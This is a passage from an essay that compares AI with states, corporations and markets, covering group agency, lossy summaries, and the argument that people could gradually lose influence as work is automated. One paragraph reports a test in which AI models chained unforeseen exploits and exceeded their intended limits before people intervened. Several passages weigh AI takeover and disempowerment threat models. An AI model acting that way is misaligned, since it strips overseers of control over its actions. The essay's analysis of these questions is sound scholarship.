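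The AI Act of 2024 goes further in one respect. Its Article 86 gives people a right to a clear explanation of the part an AI system played in a decision that seriously affects them, even if a human made the final decision. The right applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk, which include many of those used for public benefits, hiring and dismissal. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for these uses. The proposal did not postpone Article 86, but the article is hard to use without the rules that define a high-risk system. In late 2026 the machinist can therefore rely more safely on the older regulation.

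She would have clearer rights if she took up deliveries for an app. A directive on platform work, which member states had until 2 December 2026 to put into national law, lets workers demand an explanation and a review of important automated decisions. It also requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. That gives a courier a person to complain to. But people who supervise automated systems often miss the systems' mistakes, and a manager who approves hundreds of suspensions a day may know little more about the reasons than the courier does.

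## Are states and corporations already artificial agents of the same sort?

A courier who has lost her account may not care whether a program or a company procedure was to blame. Either way, she faces something that is not a person, is far more powerful than she is, and works in ways she cannot follow. Runciman argues that modern states and corporations are artificial agents, so people have dealt with such things since the seventeenth century. If he is right, states and corporations are a better precedent for the continuity view than streetcars and tin prices, because they make decisions.

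### Hobbes's artificial man

Runciman traces the idea to Thomas Hobbes, who published *Leviathan* in 1651, during the English Civil War. Hobbes asked why a watch, which moves itself by springs and wheels, should not be said to have artificial life. He compared the heart to a spring and the joints to wheels. He thought people had gone further and made an artificial man, the state, which is bigger and stronger than a natural man and exists to protect him. The book's frontispiece shows a giant whose body is made up of people.

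The historian of science George Dyson read Hobbes as describing something like a brain, in which the state combines its members' thoughts. Runciman disagrees, because Hobbes thought crowds and parliaments were usually stupider than the people in them and never credited the state with an intelligence of its own. Hobbes preferred monarchy even though a monarch might be an idiot, because the state was a machine that was supposed to work whoever was in charge. Runciman thinks the state's superhuman power is its ability to act on a scale that no person could, which does not require it to be clever.

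Some institutions were powerful and long-lived well before the modern era. The Roman Republic lasted longer than any state that exists today, and the Catholic Church has existed for two thousand years. Runciman thinks modern states and corporations are more like smart machines than like Rome, mainly because people can copy them. Denmark and South Korea have little in common, yet both became rich with roughly the same kind of state and the same kind of company.

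As these institutions spread, economies that had hardly grown for millennia began to grow very quickly, and life expectancy more than doubled. Runciman calls this "the First Singularity", after the futurists' word for a moment when AI transforms human life. He acknowledges that the period also included world wars, colonial exploitation and environmental damage.

States and corporations are the best precedent for the continuity view, since many people who live under these superhuman agents can still choose their work, sue their government and vote it out. The precedent fits the citizens of Denmark better than the peoples whom European states colonised, who had to live under the same agents with very little say in what they did.

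### How a board can decide what no director believes

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the philosopher Christian List argues that social scientists often cannot explain what organisations do without treating them as agents. Economists model firms as pursuing profit, and scholars of the Cold War modelled the United States and the Soviet Union as players in a game. List thinks this is a provisional reason to believe that such agents are real, whereas a sceptic might say that "the company decided" is just shorthand for some people in the company deciding.

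List holds that an agent represents how things are and how it would like them to be, and can act on both representations. In his view, a random collection of pedestrians is not an agent, and workers on strike are not one either, because each worker still acts as an individual even though they bring about a result together.

List developed this theory with Pettit, whose *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003) describes a case in which three judges must order a retrial if the earlier court used inadmissible evidence or if the defendant was forced to confess.

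| | Inadmissible evidence? | Forced confession? | Retrial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | No | Yes |
| Judge B | No | Yes | Yes |
| Judge C | No | No | No |
| Majority | No | No | Yes |

The majority's views are inconsistent even though each judge's views are consistent. If the judges vote only on the retrial, the defendant gets one, although neither ground for it has majority support. If they vote on each ground and derive the outcome from those votes, he does not get one, although two of the three judges think he should. Counting the judges' opinions on the retrial is therefore not enough to determine the court's view, which also depends on how their votes are combined.

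List notes that in extreme cases a group can hold a view that none of its members share. Suppose the cannery in Portugal has three directors, who agree to close the line if and only if tin will stay expensive, customers will not pay more and the line cannot switch to glass. Ana doubts the claim about tin, Bruno the one about customers and Carla the one about glass, and each accepts the other two. Each claim passes by two votes to one, so the board closes the line and the machinist loses her job, although every director would have kept the line open.

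Ana could have saved the job by pretending to doubt one of the other claims as well, so that it failed by two votes to one, or, more honestly, by pointing out the absurdity and asking for another vote. List would say that disagreement among directors does not stop the board from being an agent, as long as people need to treat it as one to explain what it does. But the machinist has some protection because the board's members are people who can see what it is about to do.

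List suggests that a group agent is a special case of AI, with social instead of electronic hardware. An early AI program ran on people. In January 1956, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had written the Logic Theorist, which proved theorems, but their computer had not arrived. Shalizi (2025), in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, quotes Simon's account of what they did one evening instead. They wrote the parts of the program on index cards and handed them to Simon's wife, his three children, the youngest of whom was nine, and some graduate students. Each person carried out one step when a higher-level part of the program called for it, and together they proved the theorems.

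### Grain, harvests and other summaries

Shalizi, a statistician, doesn't conclude from this that AI models are agents. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, puts language models in the same class as print, markets, bureaucracies and elections. In the paper's account, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is really dealing with thousands of earlier applicants whose letters helped to train it. Shalizi compares fear of uncontrollable AI to nightmares about library card catalogues going feral.

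In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Shalizi and the political scientist Henry Farrell explain that these technologies all rely on coarse-graining, which means replacing something complicated with a simpler representation that keeps only a few of its features. A price does this for the tin trade, as Hayek described, and official statistics do it for a population.

Suppose two towns have equal workforces and unemployment rates of 2 and 8 per cent. The average is 5 per cent, the same as if both towns had a rate of 5. A minister who sees only the average can act on it, but she cannot tell from it what each town's rate is, let alone who is unemployed. Farrell and colleagues call such summaries "lossy" because they discard this detail.

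Nobody could run a large economy or state without summaries of this kind, but leaving out details can be disastrous. Before 2008, central banks reduced the financial economy to a few variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where problems were growing. In Mao's China, provincial statistics exaggerated the harvests. The central authorities took crops based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved.

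Summaries also favour some people over others. In nineteenth-century Chicago, merchants sorted grain into a few grades so that buyers could trade it without inspecting it. Suppose the better grade had to be 90 per cent clean. A farmer whose grain was 88 per cent clean got the lower price, but the owner of a grain elevator could buy it, mix it with an equal amount that was 95 per cent clean, and sell the whole lot as the better grade. Farrell and Shalizi report that farmers felt robbed but struggled to organise against the grades, because the system seemed technical and the trick was hard to explain.

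Farrell and Shalizi think a language model is also a summary of an enormous body of text. Its makers train it to do well on average, so it does worse on rare or new cases, and it may give no sign when it has reached one. They quote the computer scientists Ali Alkhatib and Michael Bernstein, who say that an official handling claims can use an odd case to rethink what the policy means, while an algorithm applies the boundary it has already learned, possibly with great confidence.

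Runciman, like Farrell and Shalizi, compares AI with older institutions, but they disagree about agency. Runciman thinks states and corporations are agents, so another artificial agent is less new than it seems. Farrell and Shalizi think none of these systems has intentions, and that people have been mistaking bureaucracies and markets for agents all along. A defender of the continuity view can use either argument, but not both as they stand.

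### How far the likeness goes

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, would divide Farrell and Shalizi's list, because they think some AI systems are actors, like states and companies, but markets are not. They count something as an actor if others have to arrange their behaviour around it, treat its outputs as decisions and cannot easily bypass it. A bank that freezes an account because a fraud-detection system flagged it is responding to a decision. With a market price, such as that of tin, there is nobody to appeal to or ask for an explanation.

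The distinction is useful, but the test is rather easy to pass. Drivers arrange their behaviour around a traffic light, treat red as an instruction and cannot easily get round it. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues could exclude the traffic light because they also look for other features, such as opacity and the ability to draw on information from many people. They say they are describing how AI functions in society, not whether it has a mind. Even so, a system can be an actor in their sense without having any aims.

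AI most closely resembles a corporation in getting its aims from people. The Internet Governance Project, a research group, treats AI as one more form of control spread across many people, like prices and bureaucracies. It argues that a machine can never be truly autonomous because people have to tell it what to value. But founders and shareholders also tell a corporation what to value, and List thinks a profit-maximising firm fits economists' picture of a rational agent better than any human does. So if having aims set by others rules out agency, corporations aren't agents either.

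Group agents and AI systems differ more in what they consist of. List acknowledges that people make up a group agent but usually only cause an AI system to exist. A company can act only if some of its members do, while an AI system may need little or no human input once it is running. Farrell and colleagues would point out that today's models depend on millions of writers, tens of thousands of paid raters and a large population of users. But most of the writers have already made their contribution. A clerk can hold up a form by refusing to process it, and Simon's children could have stopped their program by putting down their cards, but someone whose old forum posts helped train a model cannot stop it by no longer posting.

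AI is also much easier to copy than a state or company. Runciman thinks modern states and companies spread almost mechanically, but that no two are ever identical and copying them is harder than it looks. A country that borrows Denmark's constitution, for example, does not get Denmark's civil servants. A firm can copy an AI model exactly and, with enough computers, run thousands of copies the same day. It can correct them all just as quickly, while a civil service has to retrain every official when the law changes.

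AI systems also act faster than institutions do. A board may meet once a month, and a parliament can take a year over a bill, so people have time to hear about a bad idea and object to it. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues point to systems that freeze accounts, remove posts or refuse benefits too quickly or too often for anyone to review each decision. This seems to be a difference of degree, because people can sometimes restore the delay. For example, a regulator could make banks wait a day before acting on an automated fraud warning, although the delay would also help some thieves.

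People have had centuries to bring institutions under the law, with mixed results. A corporation can own property, make contracts and appear in court, so a judge can fine it. But it is awkward to punish. In the words of an old saying, corporations have "neither bodies to be punished nor souls to be condemned". List describes the sinking of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* in 1987, which killed almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but the courts did not hold anyone responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm.

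An AI system usually has no property to lose, so courts have to look for a person or company behind it. List proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if its makers have built it to act morally or somebody has agreed to take on the liability. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* argues in reply that requiring moral AI is too demanding, because building it is technically difficult and a system's quality can be checked in other ways. It also questions whether an agreement to take on liability would be enough by itself.

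Protest is similarly indirect, because couriers who object to a program have to picket the company that uses it. They may also find it hard to say what they are protesting about. The Chicago farmers at least knew that there were grades. Farrell and Shalizi expect people to be in much the same position as the farmers, or a worse one, because the distinctions a model makes may not match any human concept.

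People have often brought this kind of technology under control. Governments eventually passed libel laws for print and set up deposit insurance and securities regulators for financial markets. Farrell and colleagues stress that these protections took long, organised effort and needed constant revision. A defender of the continuity view can reasonably hope for the same with AI, but the earlier efforts took decades, and the technology did not improve every few months during that time.

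Runciman cautions that states and corporations have never fully escaped their human make-up, though AI may let them do so. He worries that states, corporations and AI systems might cooperate and leave people out, since all three are inhuman and may have more in common with each other than with us. In *Cyborgs Old & New*, a review of the book, Smith writes that Runciman also regards states and corporations as the best means people have of restraining AI. This makes the caveat more serious, because if human influence over states depends on the people inside them, a government that replaced its officials with AI might become harder to control just when people needed it to restrain AI.

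### Card catalogues that finish the job

Farrell and Shalizi's argument partly depends on what AI can do, and AI has changed quickly. In 2025, Farrell and colleagues accepted that an artificial system might one day form and revise its own picture of the world and set itself new goals, as people do, but thought that all existing systems were very far from this. Shalizi went further, writing that language models have no beliefs, desires or intentions, do not reason or plan, and do not even have goals in the way a thermostat does. In May 2026, Farrell and Shalizi still considered it a category error to see large models as agents in the making.

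By then people were giving AI whole jobs to do. In *My agents are working. Are yours?*, Clark (2026) described AI agents that had read and analysed more research papers than he could, and had produced insights he might have struggled to reach. He works at the AI company Anthropic, so he is hardly neutral. Carrigan (2026), in *Why we need a machine sociology #5*, was more sceptical at first. After two weeks of experiments, he reported that agents could conceive and carry out projects with minimal instructions, and he hoped somebody would talk him out of this new opinion. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics.

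The long tasks are the stronger evidence of agency. An agent asked to repair a program runs the tests, finds that one fails and changes the code. If the test fails again, it tries something else, which a card catalogue does not do when a book is missing. The agent keeps track of the state of the program and of what would count as success, and it acts on both. That seems to satisfy List's conditions at least as well as the cannery's board does.

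Shalizi answers that telling a model to be an agent only makes it produce the kind of text that would follow a description of an agent. That may fairly describe how the model works, but some of the text consists of commands that a computer carries out, and the system keeps issuing them until the tests pass. Developers also train models by rewarding them for completing tasks, so imitation of human writing is no longer the only thing that shapes what they do. People can predict the agent's next step better by asking what it is trying to achieve than by thinking about the statistics of text.

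Solving an open problem is weaker evidence of agency, because a program can prove a theorem without pursuing any goal beyond the proof. Shalizi (2026) calls generative AI "mechanized/prosthetic tradition" in *Aware of All Internet Traditions*. He thinks it works by formula, and that human culture is also pretty formulaic. A new proof might therefore be a clever combination of old methods. This defence preserves the theory but makes the comparison to a card catalogue much less reassuring, because a catalogue can't answer a question that every author in the library failed to answer.

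The proofs also seem to conflict with the claim that models do worst on whatever is new. Models may succeed here because proofs are unusually easy to check, so a system can make a thousand bad attempts at a theorem and keep the one that works. An office has no similar way to pick out the right decision on an unusual benefits claim. If so, Farrell and Shalizi's warning still applies to much ordinary administration.

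*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) makes the narrower claim that the work of AI agents is "unsupervised execution, not autonomy", because the systems do not set their own norms and cannot be accountable. Its example is a test in which models pursuing a narrow goal strung together exploits that nobody had foreseen and went beyond their intended limits before people intervened. It argues that the models had not adopted a goal of their own. This may well be true, but they had found their own means to the goal they were given. An employee or a corporation with that much freedom would count as an agent.

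Farrell and Shalizi therefore seem wrong to deny that AI systems can be agents, at least in List's fairly modest sense. They treat "social technology" and "agent" as alternatives, but a corporation is both, since it organises the knowledge and work of thousands of people and also sues its competitors. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) cites the paper that Farrell and Shalizi wrote with Gopnik and Evans, yet describes groups of AI agents that are "beginning to fork and collaborate at scale". Timaite and Castelle raise a different doubt about AI agents by rejecting the assumption that agency is purely a property of an individual. On that view, part of what an AI agent does is the work of the people and institutions around it, which is also true of a company director.

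Most of what Farrell and Shalizi say about summaries does not depend on whether AI is an agent. They expect AI to remain lossy even if it comes close to human-level general intelligence. An agent that could run a benefits office for a month without help would still rely on the office's records, and those might still show that the machinist resigned.

Greater skill would not settle what the office should aim for either. In the 1930s, the American agency that ran public works for the unemployed had to choose between stimulating the economy and helping people immediately. Farrell and Shalizi point out that no calculation can determine how much of one is worth giving up for the other. Somebody has to decide, and an AI agent that did so would be making a political decision, however well it carried that decision out.

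## What happens to human influence if economies and states no longer need people?

If AI agents could run a benefits office, the government would not need its clerks. In *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that if employers, armies and governments stopped needing almost anyone, people could lose their influence over society little by little, even if no AI system ever tried to seize power. They call this gradual disempowerment. Their argument is the main one for the difference-in-kind view, and it starts from a premise Runciman concedes, that states and corporations have never been entirely separate from the people in them.

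### Explicit and implicit influence

The argument consists of six claims.

1. Economies, states and cultures serve human preferences fairly well at the moment, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep them that way through explicit influence, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and through implicit influence, which people have because these systems run on their work and thought.
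3. If the systems rely less on people, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Some of these systems already reward things that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so a loss of influence over one makes losses elsewhere more likely.
6. If the losses build up, people could become permanently unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and might eventually be unable even to keep themselves alive.

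Implicit influence, the less familiar idea, is the influence people have because institutions need them. A hospital that needs nurses at night has to offer a rota that nurses will accept. A nurse affects the rota even if she never complains about it, because she could work somewhere else. Similarly, a government that needs engineers has to pay for schools, so schoolchildren affect its budget without knowing it.

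People can use this influence deliberately, though much of it does not involve acting for a reason. In 1893 Belgian workers, few of whom could vote, held a general strike. Within a week parliament gave the vote to all men over 25, with extra votes for richer and better-educated men. Another general strike in 1902 failed to end the extra votes.

Explicit influence would weaken too, even though nobody has to work in order to vote. An election result takes effect only when officials, police and soldiers act on it. In August 1991 the leaders of a coup in Moscow wanted elite troops to storm the Russian parliament building. The troops' commanders refused, and the coup collapsed within three days. A president who had lost an election but commanded an automated army would need to persuade far fewer people to stay in power.

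The fourth claim is about harm that people already do to one another. A gambling company earns more from customers who cannot stop, and some of its employees may feel uneasy about tempting a man who has just lost his rent money. An AI agent could write to a million such customers, each when he is most likely to give in.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts surviving people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and will never again have a realistic way to restore it. People in that position might still be numerous and well off. A generation that gave AI most of its decisions but could take them back would not meet this definition.

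*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies their shared assumption that AI will keep improving while people lose power. Unrest or a slump in spending might well interrupt that progress. But the argument behind these scenarios requires only that AI do most jobs better or more cheaply than people, not that it improve endlessly.

### Workers and customers

People influence an economy mainly through what they buy and the work they do. Household consumption was 67.7 per cent of American GDP in the second quarter of 2024, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED series *Shares of gross domestic product*, so firms that want to grow mostly have to sell to people. Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share of GDP at about 60 per cent.

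That share has since slipped. FRED's *Share of Labour Compensation in GDP at Current National Prices* gives 56.8 per cent for 2023, the latest year in the series. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gives a narrower measure, for nonfarm businesses, of 52.7 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) uses Commerce Department figures for pay and benefits as a share of all domestic income, and projects that 2026 will be the only year since 1929 in which American workers received less than half.

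These measures count different things, so the difference between 60 and 49.6 is not a ten-point fall. AI cannot explain most of the long decline, because labour's share on FRED's measure had already fallen from 64.0 per cent in 2001 to 58.6 per cent in 2010, long before chatbots. Employers also still need people. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that Americans worked 0.2 per cent more hours in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, while output rose by 2.6 per cent.

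Labour's share of income is also a poor measure of how much an economy depends on workers. The enslaved people on an American cotton plantation in 1850 received almost none of its income, although the owner could not have grown cotton without them. Consumption's share of GDP has a similar problem. According to FRED's yearly figures, it was 81.8 per cent in 1932, when investment had collapsed and nearly a quarter of American workers had no job. In 1942, when the government badly needed workers, it was below 54 per cent because factories were making tanks. For the disempowerment argument, a better measure is what would stop if people stopped working.

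Earlier machines left people plenty of work. Power looms put hand weavers out of work, but somebody had to build and mend the looms, and cheaper cloth left customers with money to spend on other things that people made. According to the argument, AI would be different because it could also do the new jobs. A firm that kept its human staff out of loyalty would then have higher costs than its competitors and might fail.

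Most people would face this competition gradually. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which mainly studies disempowerment in single conversations, predicts that people will first compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. If these teams produce more while their human members increasingly approve whatever the assistant suggests, the economy may move away from what people value even though people still hold the jobs.

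People who lose their wages also lose influence as customers. Suppose a builder has always built family houses, but families can no longer afford them. He may earn more by building data centres for companies that sell to other companies. He hasn't decided to neglect the families, and they can still choose among the houses they can afford, but they have less influence over what he builds.

### What a strike can threaten

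States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that "life can only get so bad when you're needed." He said Western states have treated their citizens well for two or three centuries because they needed them. Countries that educated their people and gave them political power, he argued, got richer economies and better armies.

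If AI did most of the work, strikes could threaten much less of a government's revenue. Suppose, for illustration, that taxes on labour now supply 60 per cent of revenue, and half of all workers, earning average pay, go on strike. They threaten 30 per cent of revenue. If AI reduced the share from labour taxes to 5 per cent, the same strike would threaten only 2.5 per cent. Workers would still have the right to strike, and their votes would count as much as before, but a year-long strike would cost the government the same share of its annual revenue as a month-long strike does now.

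The example probably understates the difference. A general strike today also shuts factories and shops, which reduces the revenue from taxes on profits and sales, whereas automated factories would keep running during a strike. But a small group can have a lot of leverage if nobody else can do its work. A few thousand electricians who could switch off the data centres might frighten a government more than millions of other workers, at least until machines could do the electricians' work too. Their leverage would help the nurse only if they cared about nurses and used it for them.

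Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that lived on taxes from AI companies with states that live on oil. Political scientists have argued for decades about whether oil money makes governments less answerable to their people. Michael Ross (2001) studied 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more reliant on oil exports tended to be less democratic. He suggested that oil lets a government keep taxes low and spend generously, so people have less reason to demand a say. Oil also pays for a larger security force. And a country can get rich from oil without many people moving into the industrial and service jobs that tend to make them more politically demanding.

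Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) objected that oil countries differ from others in many ways, and that some were dictatorships before oil drilling began. They followed individual countries over much longer periods and found that growing reliance on resources was not associated with more authoritarian government. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross (2014) re-examined their data and found that oil did hold back moves to democracy, but only after the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries from foreign companies.

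If Andersen and Ross are right, the effect depends on whether the government itself collects the money. The comparison would then fit a country that taxed its AI companies heavily or owned them, but fit less well where most of the profit went to foreign shareholders. The evidence is also mainly about why dictatorships last rather than whether democracies fall. Norway was a well-established democracy when companies struck oil there in 1969, and it still is one.

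Norway's example offers limited reassurance about AI. Oil revenue replaced some of the taxes the state needed, but the state still needed Norwegians to staff its hospitals, ministries and army. AI could replace both taxpayers and workers at once, which has not happened in any oil state.

Qatar complicates the argument that people have influence because the economy needs their work. Foreigners make up most of its population and do most of its work, yet they have almost no political influence, because employers can send any one of them home and hire another. Qatari citizens do much less of the work and live far better, though the ruling family holds most of the power. Being needed gives workers influence only if they can collectively refuse to work and are hard to replace.

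### Culture, and how losses spread

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the need to keep followers alive and productive has, until now, limited how cultures change. Tom Davidson praises this point in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as rough notes. The Shakers, an American Christian sect that forbade sex, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and now have only a handful. If machines did the work and made most of the films, songs and arguments, a movement could harm its followers badly and still spread.

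Davidson doubts that culture would come to harm people, because they would still pay for it and would not knowingly buy what hurt them. He also expects that people exploited by AI would visibly do badly, and that others would copy those who were flourishing. Kulveit replied that culture shapes what customers want. He pointed out that people with little money in India and Pakistan run anonymous accounts that influence what very rich Americans believe. Kulveit seems right that spending power is a weak protection, because viewers can turn off a programme they dislike but may not notice that a year of programmes has changed their tastes.

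A loss of human influence in one part of society could spread to others. Suppose a company replaces its staff with AI and makes larger profits. It can spend some of those profits on candidates who oppose limits on AI, and a government that relies on the company's taxes has its own reasons to oppose them. Both can then pay for persuasive material that presents human workers as slow and unsafe. If voters come to believe it, they are less likely to object when the next company replaces its staff.

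Davidson asked why the process shouldn't run the other way. People who start with influence over the economy, the state and culture might use each to protect the others. Voters could tax AI profits and share the money, and people with money could pay for the journalism that keeps voters informed. The question is fair, because feedback alone doesn't determine which way the process runs. If anything tips the balance against people, it is competition, because a company or country that hands more work to AI gains an advantage at once, while the people who might restrain it have to organise first.

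### Whether human owners would stay in charge

Davidson accepts that people may stop earning wages but not that they would therefore lose control of the economy. People own the shares and the machines, so if nobody earned wages, all income would go to human owners, and AI could invest it for them. Even if AI systems earned wages, competition might push those wages down to the cost of the computers the systems run on, leaving them nothing to save. Governments could tax whatever remained.

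Kulveit answered that ownership is only as safe as the state that enforces it, so people who live on their investments depend more heavily on that state. Davidson asked why, since property already depends completely on the state. Another co-author replied that people who can work have something to fall back on. If the nurse lost her pension savings, she could still go to work. If she were retired, or if no hospital wanted nurses, the same loss could leave her destitute.

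Kulveit also thinks that people can own something on paper and have no say over it. His example is Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Centuries ago, kings had a good deal of say over customs and could spend the money. The authority is still named after the king, but he no longer has that control.

The example supports Davidson in one respect, because English kings noticed that they were losing power. Charles I fought a civil war to keep his and was executed in 1649, and James II fled the country in 1688. Owners who saw that they were losing power might also fight to keep it, and they would have AI advisers to warn them.

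Davidson therefore expects power to end up with a small number of owners, executives and officials instead. If AI systems reliably do what these people want, he cannot see why the few dozen who control the leading states and companies would compete until they all lost control, since they are few enough to make a deal. He guesses that everyone losing power despite reliable AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI that does not do what people want.

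Kulveit thinks this misunderstands large organisations, whose nominal leaders often serve the organisation more than they command it. He expects a government's AI systems to serve the government as an institution, with ministers approving the systems' recommendations. If the systems instead obeyed one president personally, the country would be moving towards dictatorship, and he expects both officials and citizens to resist that. A co-author added that leaders might knowingly accept a bad bargain, such as a hundred years of wealth and power in return for letting AI take over afterwards. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* treats disempowerment as the default even if every AI system obeys its user, because each user has a reason to give their system more power.

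Davidson has the better case on whether every human would lose control, though much depends on AI advisers telling their owners the truth. Whether a few dozen people escape that loss matters less to the nurse than it might seem. The richest tenth of American households own about two-thirds of household wealth and the poorer half own about 2.5 per cent, so in an economy without wages most people would have very little to live on or bargain with unless somebody chose to share.

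Concentrated power might be worse for freedom than a drift that nobody controls. In Pettit's terms, a market cannot dominate the nurse, but a few dozen people who own the machines and command the automated police can if they do not have to answer to her.

Davidson gives two more reasons for patience. He thinks handing decisions to trustworthy AI could be very good, since people are often selfish and incompetent. He also thinks a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and respond. The first reason is about results, and Wall's example of a person who gets exactly the life she wants without any control over it shows why results may not be all that matters. The second is reasonable, but the strike example suggests that people who wait until the loss is obvious will have less to bargain with.

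### Whether people had this influence to begin with

*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* accepts most of the mechanism but disagrees about its starting conditions. *Human Empowerment in an AI Society* treats disempowerment as something that already happens whenever people lose influence over their lives or the institutions they belong to. If these papers are right, the first of the six claims overstates how much influence people have now. Researchers disagree about how much influence ordinary Americans have on policy.

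History also suggests that needing people's work does not reliably protect them. Mao's government depended on peasants for its harvests about as completely as a government can, yet this did not save them from the famine that followed its false harvest figures. The peasants had no safe way to correct the figures. They had implicit influence in Kulveit's sense, but it failed to protect them because they had so little explicit influence.

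Pensioners, by contrast, have mostly stopped working, yet politicians in many democracies are afraid to cut their pensions. Votes can evidently protect people whose work nobody needs. A defender of the argument could reply that pensioners live among workers who love them and expect to grow old themselves, and that a government would need the help of officials and soldiers with elderly parents to cancel pensioners' votes. That reply is plausible, but it limits the danger to societies where hardly anyone's work is needed, since pensioners show that everyone can keep a say even when some people's work is not.

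The outcome is no better if people have less influence to begin with. If companies and governments already ignore people's interests when doing so does them little harm, they will have even more reason to ignore them once they need people less.

### An AI representative for everyone

Davidson suggests that giving everyone an AI that actively represented their political interests could solve many of the problems of overseeing an automated state. The nurse's representative could read every bill, tell her which clauses affected her pension and object on her behalf. It could also help her act with others. If she disliked what her pension fund owned, it could take just an afternoon to find thousands of savers who agreed with her.

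A good representative would help people most with explicit influence, which they often fail to use because they are busy or do not know what is happening. It would do much less for implicit influence. A representative can tell a nurse that a law will harm her and organise a million people who agree, but if the government ignores them, they still need something to withhold. Even with an excellent negotiator, employees are in a weak position if their employer no longer needs them.

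She would also have to trust the representative. A company would probably build it and might sell a better one to richer customers. A representative that knew all her opinions would also be well placed to change them. If it decided for itself what her interests were, it could win her many things that she had no part in choosing.

AI agents may get in one another's way even when each is loyal to the person it represents. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one AI agent serving several users with teams in which each user had their own agent. The study ran 77 scenarios in four simulated settings, where the users shared a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, or a queue for software changes. Teams whose agents could talk to one another did worse than the single agent in all four settings.

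In the first setting, researchers gave their agents jobs that together needed more computing than the budget allowed, so the agents had to prioritise. With Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5, a single agent achieved 64 per cent of the best possible result. Teams achieved 30 per cent when their agents could send messages and 7 per cent when they could not. Larger teams also had more idle agents. With a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5, 66 per cent of agents did something in teams of four, and 10 per cent did in teams of sixteen.

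At the clinic, the agents had to fit urgent patients into a full calendar, which meant rebooking somebody else. When each patient gave all the relevant facts in one call, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol succeeded 96.8 per cent of the time as a single agent and 92.8 per cent as a team. When the facts came in over several calls, the single agent succeeded 92.6 per cent of the time, but the team only 56.9 per cent. In most of the cases that Opus 5 teams missed, the agent handling the booking had all the facts it needed but still did not book the patient in time.

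The group orders most resemble politics, because one user asked for something specific that affected the others, such as paying more than an even share so the others could pay less. The single agent honoured the request about twice as often as the team did. In nearly every team run, someone sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent saw it before ordering in only 47 to 67 per cent of runs, depending on the model. In most runs, at least one agent made a change that contradicted the request.

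Paliskara and colleagues also found remedies. The Opus 5 clinic team's score rose from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, above the single agent's 84.3, with stricter instructions about booking urgent patients, acting on information from other callers and finishing a booking before ending the call. For group orders, they reran cases in which the team had failed. The Opus 5 team succeeded in 45.5 per cent of these cases when it tried again with no changes, and in 73.1 per cent when a rule blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. A team leader helped a good deal with the computing budget but made almost no difference to the group orders.

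AI representatives may also fail because they think alike. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had groups of 50 GPT agents choose between two roads. When they added one sentence warning that others might follow a routing tip, the agents crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty. In mixed groups, people increasingly took the road the agents avoided. With 15 agents and 5 people, the agents' journeys averaged 80 minutes and the people's averaged 44. A million political representatives built on the same model might all make the same concession, each expecting the others to refuse.

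Neither experiment tested voting or lawmaking. Paliskara and colleagues could score their teams because they had decided beforehand which jobs and appointments mattered most, and nobody can do that for a country. Their best-performing alternative, a single agent representing everyone, would also defeat the purpose of the proposal, because whoever controlled that agent would have the concentrated power that Davidson fears.

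The remedies look more promising, since several resemble the rules of a parliament, where a speaker decides the order of business and members receive amendments before they vote. Representatives might do fairly well in such institutions, though Paliskara and colleagues warn that a leader will not always be available when agents have unplanned meetings. People would have to agree on the rules and get governments and companies to accept them, which would be much easier while a strike could still threaten 30 per cent of revenue.

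## Does it matter if no human being understands a system?

People who write rules for AI representatives, or for banks, need to know roughly how those systems behave. The historian Yuval Noah Harari thinks AI could leave no one who understands finance even that well. He spoke in May 2024 at a conference of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, in a session recorded as *In conversation with Yuval Noah Harari* (2024). According to The Sociable's *AI in the financial system could spell ‘the end of democracy’* (2024), he guessed that "maybe one percent of the population" really understands how the financial system works, then asked what would happen if AI made finance so complicated that the number fell to zero.

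Harari thought it would matter, because voters could no longer hold anyone accountable for an economy that even presidents and central bankers didn't understand. Since so much of politics is about the economy, he thought this would end democracy. In an interview with Bruce Edwards of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), he described how it might happen. He said people had invented every financial device so far, but AI could invent ones that no human being can understand, and nobody can regulate what they don't understand.

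Nobody has measured the one per cent figure. One per cent of Americans would be about 3.4 million people, roughly half the number who work in the country's finance and insurance industry. Most of those workers would probably admit to knowing only their own part of the industry.

### Who understands finance now

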